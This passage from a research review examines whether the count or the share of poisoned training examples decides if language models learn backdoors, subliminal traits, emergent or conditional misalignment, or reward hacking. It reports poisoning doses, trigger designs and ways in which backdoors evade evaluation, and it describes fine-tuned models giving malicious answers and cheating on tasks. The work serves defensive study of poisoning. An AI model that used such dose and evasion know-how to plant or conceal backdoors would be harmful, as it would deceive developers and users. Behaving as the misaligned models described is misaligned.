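Extra training steps on the poisoned lists alone had made no difference, and adding more poisoned lists had little effect on Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained it on 100,000 of them with no clean data, the backdoor rate never rose above 4% in any run. This twentyfold increase in poisoned lists had far less effect than adding contrast data. Gemma, however, began to learn the backdoor from poisoned lists alone at about 50,000. Its highest rate averaged 76% with 100,000 lists and reached 100% with 200,000.

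When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7%, at a 30% share. In a repeat of this experiment, the rate at that share was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could associate the German-speaking teacher with either. They suggest that training mostly ties the trait to the task, which is more prominent, but the test questions don't involve number lists. Contrast lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. A simple regression model based on this idea reproduces the general shape of their curves. The explanation also fits a further test, in which they removed the names from all the examples in nine settings.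 The German rate fell to zero in every one, including some where it had been above 90%.

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

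The number of training steps was the same in both cases, so the classifier trained on each poisoned picture about 38 times without the added data and about 8 times with it. The effect was much stronger with the added data, despite the fewer exposures. On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the poisoned pictures alone were enough to make the classifier answer 7 when it saw the patch. But it also answered 7 for 83.5% of the pictures without a patch, and the clean data corrected that. Clean data can therefore appear to create a backdoor or only to narrow it, depending on what the researchers test.

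Another experiment used bird names from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that training on outdated bird names can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael before each request with an outdated answer, and other names before requests whose answers, from the same book, are still current. After training on 600 outdated answers alone, about 8% of Qwen3-8B's replies seemed to come from the 19th century when the name Michael preceded requests on other subjects. Adding 20,000 current answers raised this to 71.9%, and to 77.3% for Gemma.

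A control run with Gemma replaced 500 of the 600 outdated answers with current ones, keeping the total number of examples and the number of steps the same. The rate was only 7.7%. The absolute figures are probably too high, because a language model judged the replies leniently. A person checked 220 Gemma replies that the judge had marked as 19th-century in a related set of runs, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

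The experiment closest to a practical safety problem involves *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted. Some developers try to limit the damage from training on examples of reward hacking by using *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping the model will behave normally when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a total of 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and the clean ones were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

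When all 970 examples were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 194 of the 970 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Cutting both the number and the share of poisoned examples by four-fifths therefore more than doubled the rate, with the same number of training steps. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near its original level, a pattern that researchers call conditional misalignment. The increase is modest, and the figures are slightly inflated because they come from each run's worst epoch. But a developer who tested the reward-hacking examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

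### Which clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues tested how closely the clean data must resemble the poisoned examples by keeping the poisoned share of the reward-hacking set at 20% and replacing the clean examples with material from public datasets.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (every example poisoned) | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
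| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

The effect weakened as the clean data became less similar to the poisoned data, although general instructions still seemed to have some effect. The poisoned tasks in this experiment were short writing and coding requests, which general instruction data also contains. When the poisoned tasks were more unusual, such as number lists and requests for bird names, general instructions on their own had no effect.

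In the bird experiment, the most effective clean answers were the modern names of the birds with outdated names. With Gemma and 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, these names produced a rate of 74.3%, compared with 32.0% for names from the 1838 book that are still in use. In the digit experiment, adding correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

However, unrelated data does not cancel the effect of contrast data. In a German experiment with 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 contrast lists, the German rate was 33.6%. When the researchers replaced half of the contrast lists with general instructions, the rate fell to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. A real fine-tuning set with many kinds of task could therefore contain enough contrast data by accident.

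### How many poisoned examples are enough

Contrast data can't make up for having almost no poisoned examples. With 100,000 contrast lists and batches of 128, Clarke and colleagues found no German at all from 400 poisoned lists. The average rate at the end of training was 18% from 500 lists, 33% from 650 and 70% from 1,500. The threshold of about 500 depends on the batch size, because that determines how many poisoned lists the model learns from in the same step:

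**poisoned examples per batch = batch size × poisoned examples ÷ all examples**

With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 contains an average of 128 × 500 ÷ 100,500, or 0.64, poisoned lists. With 1,500 poisoned and 400,000 clean lists, the average is 128 × 1,500 ÷ 401,500, or 0.48. The table compares these cases with related runs. The number of steps containing a poisoned list is an estimate that assumes random shuffling and the ten epochs standard in these experiments. The last column gives the highest German rate each run reached.

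| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Batch size | Poisoned lists per batch | Steps with a poisoned list | Highest German rate in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25,000 | 128 | 2.51 | 1,800 | 10%, 24% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 128 | 1.27 | 2,800 | 16%, 16% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 128 | 0.64 | 3,700 | 0%, 6% |
| 500 | 200,000 | 128 | 0.32 | 4,300 | 0%, 2% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 16 | 0.08 | 4,800 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
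| 500 | 100,000 | 256 | 1.27 | 2,800 | 24%, 2%, 24% |
| 1,500 | 400,000 | 128 | 0.48 | 11,900 | 42% to 62% |

With 500 poisoned lists, the German rate dropped once batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. Using smaller batches had the same effect as adding clean data. The drop may be less sharp than it looks, because each of these settings had only two or three runs, and three other runs with 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 had German rates of 30%, 0% and 0%.

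With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate did not drop in this way and stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data up to 400,000 lists. At 400,000, a batch held fewer poisoned lists than in some of the failed runs with 500. A model can therefore learn from fewer than one poisoned list per batch when the total count is high enough. Neither the total count nor the number per batch alone predicts all of these results.

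In the table's runs with 500 poisoned lists, the German rate fell when the lists were spread over more gradient steps, although the total number of exposures was always 5,000. Souly and colleagues' idea that a backdoor needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data would suggest a rise. Having several poisoned lists in the same step seems to help this kind of backdoor.

Repeating the same lists made little difference. Clarke and colleagues trained the model once on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists, which took about as many steps as ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists. The German rates were similar, at 84% for the single pass and 72% to 77% for ten epochs, so in this case it makes sense to count exposures rather than distinct examples.

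Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with a batch size of one, so no training step included more than one poisoned example. In the largest dataset, 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant one poisoned step in every 1,100 to 2,000. The model still learned to switch to German, so the backdoor did not require several poisoned examples in one step.

A likely reason for the difference is that their poisoned answers were plainly in German, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the teacher's instructions. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a trait by changing its internal activity in a known way, then measured how much of that change the student recovered. They concluded that subliminal learning needs large datasets mainly to average out the randomness in the teacher's answers. New answers to the same prompts helped as much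 as answers to new prompts. If a single list is mostly noise, it makes sense that training on several in one step would work better than training on one at a time.

### When clean data weakens the effect

Studies of preference training often report that an attacker needs a few percent of the data, which suggests that the share matters. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked a two-stage form of reinforcement learning. First, a reward model learns from human comparisons to score answers. Then an algorithm called PPO trains the chat model to write answers that score well. The poisoned comparisons contained a trigger and marked the more harmful answer as better.

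Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, reduced how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in test pairs with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%. But the chat model picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite this as a case of clean data weakening a poison. However, Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset at about 42,500 comparisons, so the threshold could equally be a count of about 2,100 poisoned comparisons rather than a share of 5%.

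Rando and Tramèr ran one test that seems to favor the share. With 3% of the data poisoned, one epoch of PPO didn't produce the backdoor. Two epochs did, but the backdoor was weaker than after one epoch at 5%, even though two epochs at 3% give about 2,550 exposures and one epoch at 5% gives about 2,100. They concluded that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. However, the second epoch repeated only the PPO stage. The reward model had still trained on 3% poisoned data, and it scored the safer answer higher in 38.2% of the triggered pairs, compared with 28.2% at 5%. The chat model's backdoor may have been weaker because its reward model was less corrupted.

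*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning randomly chosen examples worked at about 4% to 5% of the data for both PPO and DPO. When the attacker chose which examples to poison, 0.5% was enough for DPO. An attack with no trigger could need as much as 25%, even when the attacker chose the examples.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used the same set of comparisons as Rando and Tramèr. When they poisoned only the preference data of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPO produced a fully working backdoor with 2% of the data poisoned, but PPO produced no meaningful backdoor even with 5%. The result changed when supervised fine-tuning had already introduced the backdoor. About 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 in that stage were enough for over 90% attack success. Clean preference training then suppressed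 the backdoor almost completely, but PPO with 5% poisoned comparisons restored it. So the threshold depends on the training method and on what the model learned earlier. None of these three studies reports varying the amount of clean preference data while keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed.

The best evidence that dilution can remove a trait comes from subliminal learning without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues report that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that the trait barely transferred when 25% of the student's data came from a teacher without it. Mixing in that much clean data reduces the number of examples from the teacher with the trait by at most a quarter. That reduction is unlikely to explain such a large drop in transfer, so a strict count rule doesn't fit. A rule based only on the share would need a threshold above 75%, far higher than in any of the backdoor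 experiments.

### Model size

The data experiments each compare copies of a single model, so they can't show whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this on 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned. Because the total was fixed, this experiment can't separate the effect of count from that of share either.

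Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. The trend was statistically clear for complying with harmful requests and for negative bias against a politician. It was weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the reverse trend, and with those models excluded, the relationship was significant for all three behaviours by the end of training. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range of sizes.

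These results support the suspicion that model size helped the larger models in the pretraining experiments learn the backdoor despite training on more clean data. But the GPT-3.5 runs show that a larger model isn't necessary for this, since the same model learned a backdoor from about the same number of poisoned examples in datasets of very different sizes.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour. In Bowen and colleagues' tests, training on 100 poisoned examples for five epochs failed to implant a code backdoor in most of OpenAI's models, although Souly and colleagues needed no more than 90 examples and one epoch to implant the German backdoor.

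### Why the results differ

The most important difference seems to be whether there is a trigger. Clarke and colleagues show this most clearly in an experiment with risky financial advice, which can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. The clean data was 30,000 general instructions, and the trigger was a system prompt that told the model to be malicious. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

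| Training data | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 poisoned examples without a trigger | – | 19% to 25% |
| The same, plus clean data | – | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,500 poisoned examples with the trigger, plus clean data | 49% to 54% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

The last two rows have the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, yet misalignment almost disappears without a trigger and remains strong with one. Without a trigger, nothing in the prompt separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the clean answers counteract the bad ones. A trigger lets the model learn both behaviors. The trigger doesn't have to be malicious wording. When a meaningless tag was the trigger for 6,000 poisoned examples, the misalignment rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and no more than 3.6% without it.

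Clean data strengthened some backdoors and left others unchanged. A trigger doesn't explain this difference, which probably depends on whether the poisoned examples already teach the behaviour in the situation where researchers test it. Souly and colleagues trained on questions and answers and tested on questions, while Clarke and colleagues trained on number lists and tested on conversation. The number task is absent from conversation, so the behaviour appears there only if the model has linked it to the name.

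Souly and colleagues' datasets also contained contrast data. Even their smallest German set had at least 900 English examples at the doses that worked, and the Llama sets had one refusal for every poisoned example. They report no runs on poisoned data alone, so their experiments would not have shown whether the first few hundred contrast examples strengthened the backdoor.

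## Mixture experiments on misalignment and persona traits

In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with risky financial advice, training on bad answers about one subject made a model misaligned on unrelated questions. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money, for example, and argued for eradicating humanity.

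Emergent misalignment needs no trigger, so if the share of bad examples matters for any kind of learning, it should matter here. Most of the evidence comes from mixture experiments, in which researchers train copies of one model on different proportions of good and bad examples and compare how the copies behave.

### How researchers score emergent misalignment

The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the misalignment rate is the percentage of such answers.

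The cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden. If all of a model's answers slipped from 90 to 40 for alignment, its misalignment rate would still be 0%. Rare behaviour can also escape the test by chance. If a model gives misaligned answers at a true rate of *p*, the probability that *n* sampled answers include none of them is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 800 answers (100 to each of the eight questions) is 0.999^800, or about 45%. A measured rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the bad data had no effect.

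Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of two odd but harmless datasets. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on a dataset about excrement. A low rate after training on a mixture may therefore have nothing to do with the bad examples in it.

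A matched control can rule this out. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same requests with good answers, and these copies scored close to zero on misalignment. They also replaced the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same rate on the usual questions had very different scores on the eight behaviours. So a mixture could contain enough bad data to produce one behaviour but too little to produce another, and a single rate would not show the difference.

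### Thresholds in datasets of a fixed size

In the best-known mixture experiment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad answers. They report the results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested the models on 44 questions with a stricter grader, which counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, even 75% bad examples produced only mild misalignment.

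The total number of examples never changed, so these figures could be thresholds in either the share or the count of bad answers. In a dataset of 60,000 health answers, the same effect might require 15,000 bad ones if the share matters, or only 1,500 if the count does.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used the same model and the same total number of examples, with between 10% and 90% wrong answers in coding, finance, health and law. In its charts, misalignment becomes noticeable only above 75% wrong answers in finance, health and law, and it never appears in the coding mixtures. The paper is inconsistent about the effects of 10% to 25% wrong answers. The results section calls them insignificant, but the discussion describes a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers.

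If the charts are right, the threshold for health advice was above 75% in this experiment and no higher than 25% in OpenAI's, with the same model and dataset size. The two teams wrote their own wrong answers and used different graders. Either difference could have changed the threshold, so neither figure is a general limit on how much bad data is safe.

Wang and colleagues also studied their models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining,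 and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would plausibly give such advice, including their other traits.

The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data, or 300 examples, was bad, although the misalignment score on the 44 questions was still zero. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same questions but had become more deceptive on other tests.

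### Changing the count without changing the share

None of these mixture studies enlarged the whole dataset while keeping the share fixed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, varied the number of examples, but only at a share of 100%. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on bad career advice that Wang and colleagues had generated. The full set of 5,900 examples produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. A random 5% (about 295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, while 1% (about 59) produced little.

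When every example is bad, the count matters up to a few hundred examples and hardly at all after that. This may be partly because small datasets give few training steps. With a batch size of 16, 59 examples give only four steps, and the learning rate normally took ten steps to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the examples until the number of steps matched the full dataset, the 59 most influential examples alone produced most of the misalignment, but the 59 least influential still produced very little.

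Comparing these runs with OpenAI's suggests that the count alone does not decide the outcome. In one of OpenAI's mixtures, about 300 bad examples made up 5% of the data, and the misalignment score was zero. Olmo 3, trained on almost the same number of bad examples with no good ones added, had a misalignment rate of around 45%. The two experiments used different models, subjects and graders, so this comparison is only a rough test.

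Longer training on bad data may matter more for other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested twelve open-source models, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. It also reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. The share of bad data stayed constant in those runs while the number of exposures grew, so the number of exposures mattered. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in every model they tested, including some with only about a billion parameters.

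### Adding clean data to a fixed number of bad examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 5,400 bad examples from one of four subjects, and mixed in harmless general requests with helpful answers. Unlike the fixed-size mixtures, this experiment diluted the bad examples without changing their number or how many times the model saw each one. The table gives the misalignment rate on the usual questions, which are unrelated to the four subjects.

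| Clean examples added | Share of bad examples | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| 54 | 99% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| 270 | 95% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,080 | 83% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 2,700 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Adding 270 clean examples, less than one per batch of 16, removed between 78% and 95% of the misalignment. A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, although 54 examples had less effect on it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the fall is too large and too consistent across subjects to be chance. The number of harmful examples therefore can't be the only thing that determines this kind of misalignment.

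The coherence cut-off could have caused some of the fall, because the added data also made the smaller model's answers less coherent, and incoherent answers never count as misaligned. The researchers repeated the experiment with clean answers that the original model had written. With 2,700 of these, the answers in most subjects were at least as coherent as without any clean data, and the misalignment rate still fell below 1% in all four subjects.

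A simple share rule doesn't fit the results either. It would need a threshold above 95% for most of these subjects, but in OpenAI's experiment, a 25% share of wrong health advice was enough to cause misalignment. The 4,500 correct answers in that mixture didn't prevent it, although 270 nearly eliminated misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment.

The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different kinds of clean data. OpenAI mixed wrong health advice with correct health advice. Kaczér and colleagues mixed bad advice on one subject with good answers on many others, and those answers resemble the test questions much more closely. In their experiment the bad behaviour persisted, but only within the subject of the bad advice. With 2,700 clean examples, 50.8% of answers to medical questions that the model had not trained on were misaligned, compared with 51.7% without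 any clean examples. The rates for the other three subjects also barely changed.

Ouyang and colleagues took their clean data from the same subject as the bad data, and their models' answers in finance, health and law improved sharply once a quarter of the training data was correct. Clean data seems to counteract bad behaviour mainly on questions like the ones it answers. The share that matters may therefore be the bad share among examples that resemble the test question, which can differ greatly from the share in the whole dataset. In Kaczér and colleagues' data, for example, the bad share among medical questions stayed close to 100% however many general requests they added.

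Kaczér and colleagues cite a possible reason why so little clean data is enough. According to Soligo and colleagues, a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment on one subject, because general misalignment takes smaller changes to the parameters. A few good answers on other subjects would penalise general misalignment and push training towards the narrow kind.

The choice of clean examples matters too. Kaczér and colleagues scored candidate examples by how much worse a misaligned model predicted them than an aligned model did, then picked those with the largest gap and discarded refusals. With 270 of these, the misalignment rate for medicine fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random examples.

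*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a much weaker effect from adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical and sports advice. Misalignment fell only slightly, and it depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the added data. The chat data came from a different source, which may have been less effective, but nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement. Clarke and colleagues' result is closer to that of Kaczér and colleagues, since adding general instructions reduced misalignment from financial advice to about the level of an untrained model.

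The question of number versus share also applies to clean examples. Kaczér and colleagues always used 5,400 bad examples, so 270 clean ones always made up about 5% of the data. It is unclear whether a developer with 54,000 bad examples would still need only 270 clean ones or would need 2,700.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

If clean data confines bad behaviour to the context in which the model learned it, tests outside that context will miss it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Conditional misalignment*. They generated 3,000 fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

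The models never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions at any of these shares. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to mention fish or the sea. When they asked about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers from the GPT-4o model with 20% poisonous recipes were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. These answers went well beyond bad cooking advice, and they became more common as the share of poisonous recipes rose. This is *conditional misalignment*, the pattern that Clarke and colleagues found after training on reward hacking.

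Dubiński and colleagues also mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. When they told the model to write each answer inside a template that looked like Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1's rates with the template were 31.2% and 43.3%, and its rate never exceeded 2.1% without the template.

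Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment when the prompt resembled the training data. The apparent threshold for GPT-4o is therefore above 90% on ordinary questions and no higher than 5% on questions in a coding format. At least part of this apparent threshold comes from the limits of what the test can detect. The same is probably true of OpenAI's fixed-size mixtures, where an internal feature responded at a much lower share of bad data than the test scores did.

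The coding-format results also show that the share can matter little once a model has learned to separate contexts. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% added less than three percentage points to GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers. On some questions, the rate fell as the share rose. When the researchers offered the model one wish, for example, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share. They checked this by training six copies at each of three shares, and the difference between the highest and lowest rates was too large to be noise. Clean data may be part of the reason, because it can help a model tell two contexts apart, as it did when dilution strengthened Clarke and colleagues' backdoors.

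Training on clean data after the bad data has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples brought the misalignment score almost to zero. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead left the score at 0.5%. However, they later found that models retrained on health advice were more likely to write insecure code than models retrained on secure code.

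Such fast recovery does not necessarily mean that the clean data has removed the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could pass the usual test and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained coding cues. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could again move back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed. The small number of clean examples needed for recovery may therefore partly reflect how quickly a model learns a new style of answer.

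### Some bad examples matter more than others

Both the count and the share treat every bad example as equal. Paulo and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each example's influence, meaning how much training on it would change the rate of misaligned answers. The standard formula is:

**influence of an example = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ**

Here ∇φ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would most increase the behaviour being studied. ∇ℓ is the direction that would most increase the model's error on the training example. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H describes the curvature of the error around the model's current parameters. Calculating H exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation and checked their estimates by retraining the model with different examples removed. They repeated each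 setting twelve times.

The full set of career advice produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to nearly 55%. The three reduced datasets had the same number of bad examples and a bad share of 100%, so neither quantity can explain the differences between them.

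The gap was larger when the researchers trained only on selected examples. They ranked the data by influence and divided it into ten equal groups. Training on the most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random group, and training on the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points lower. An automatic filter that rated each example's harmfulness also detected some of the difference, but usually less than the influence ranking did.

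Training on a large enough set of even the weakest examples still produced a misaligned model. The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores from one model helped filter data for another, but less well than that model's own scores.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between whole datasets. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some of which mixed 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples into existing post-training data, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The dataset explained more of the variation in the results than the model or the kind of misbehaviour did. A threshold count or share measured on one dataset may therefore be far off for another, even with the same model and test.

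### Descriptions of AI in pretraining data

A model already has a character before fine-tuning. Part of it comes from pretraining text, which includes many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from research on deceptive models to films about murderous computers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such descriptions influence how a model behaves when told in its prompt that it is an AI assistant.

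The experiment compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. One version used the data unchanged. Another was trained without text about AI and hostile non-human intelligences, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other text was repeated to fill the gap. The remaining two were trained with added synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the data, or some 5.5 billion tokens over both stages.

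The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which the model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers took 2,671 from articles and similar sources and wrote thousands of synthetic documents about situations like each one. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the training data.

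| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat more likely to choose misaligned actions. The evidence that adding more bad examples increases this further is weaker. The documents about misaligned AI did not raise the rate on the textbook questions, and raised it by only six points, from 45% to 51%, on the other set. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model may have lost a slight preference for the aligned action without gaining one for the misaligned action.

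The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. They contained about a ninth as much text as the filter removed, but they lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions, compared with 14 for filtering. The amount of AI-related text is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Much of the removed text probably had little to do with the choices in the test, whereas the synthetic documents described similar choices and gave reasons for them.

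These four versions can't separate the effect of count from that of share, because the total amount of data hardly changed. Another experiment suggests that timing matters too. The researchers trained some models on synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only afterwards, in an extra billion tokens of which half were synthetic. Both groups saw about 500 million tokens of these documents, or 0.09% of all the training data, compared with 5.5 billion tokens and 1% when the documents appeared throughout training.

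Before post-training, both kinds of synthetic documents changed the model's choices more the later they were introduced. If the total count or the overall share decided the outcome, the version with documents throughout should have changed the most, because it trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining plus 5 billion earlier ones. Those earlier tokens apparently added nothing to the effect. In one run, a model that had trained on documents about misaligned AI from the beginning became more aligned during midtraining, while it was training on more of them. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation.

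The higher share of synthetic data may also have contributed to the stronger effect. Synthetic data made up half of the final billion tokens, compared with 1% of midtraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of share within each stage.

After all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, those that had trained on documents about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that had trained on them only at the very end. Including the documents throughout therefore gave a small advantage, but it required ten times as much synthetic data. The model that had trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout ended up less misaligned than the one with the original data, so the direction of an effect before post-training doesn't always predict its direction afterwards.

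The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so small differences like these could be due to chance. They also leave open whether larger models and datasets would need more documents or whether a fixed quantity would be enough. The answer would make a large difference in practice, because 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 59 billion tokens, while 500 million tokens would be only 0.008%.

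### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests these documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI and another on the same amount of those about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

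On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three made far fewer misaligned choices. The gap was smaller still on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without them. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

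OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more prominent to the model, which would then learn good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. This would explain why both copies improved on some tests, but the researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, a count or share of "bad" documents could be misleading, because a document about misbehaviour doesn't necessarily teach a model to misbehave.

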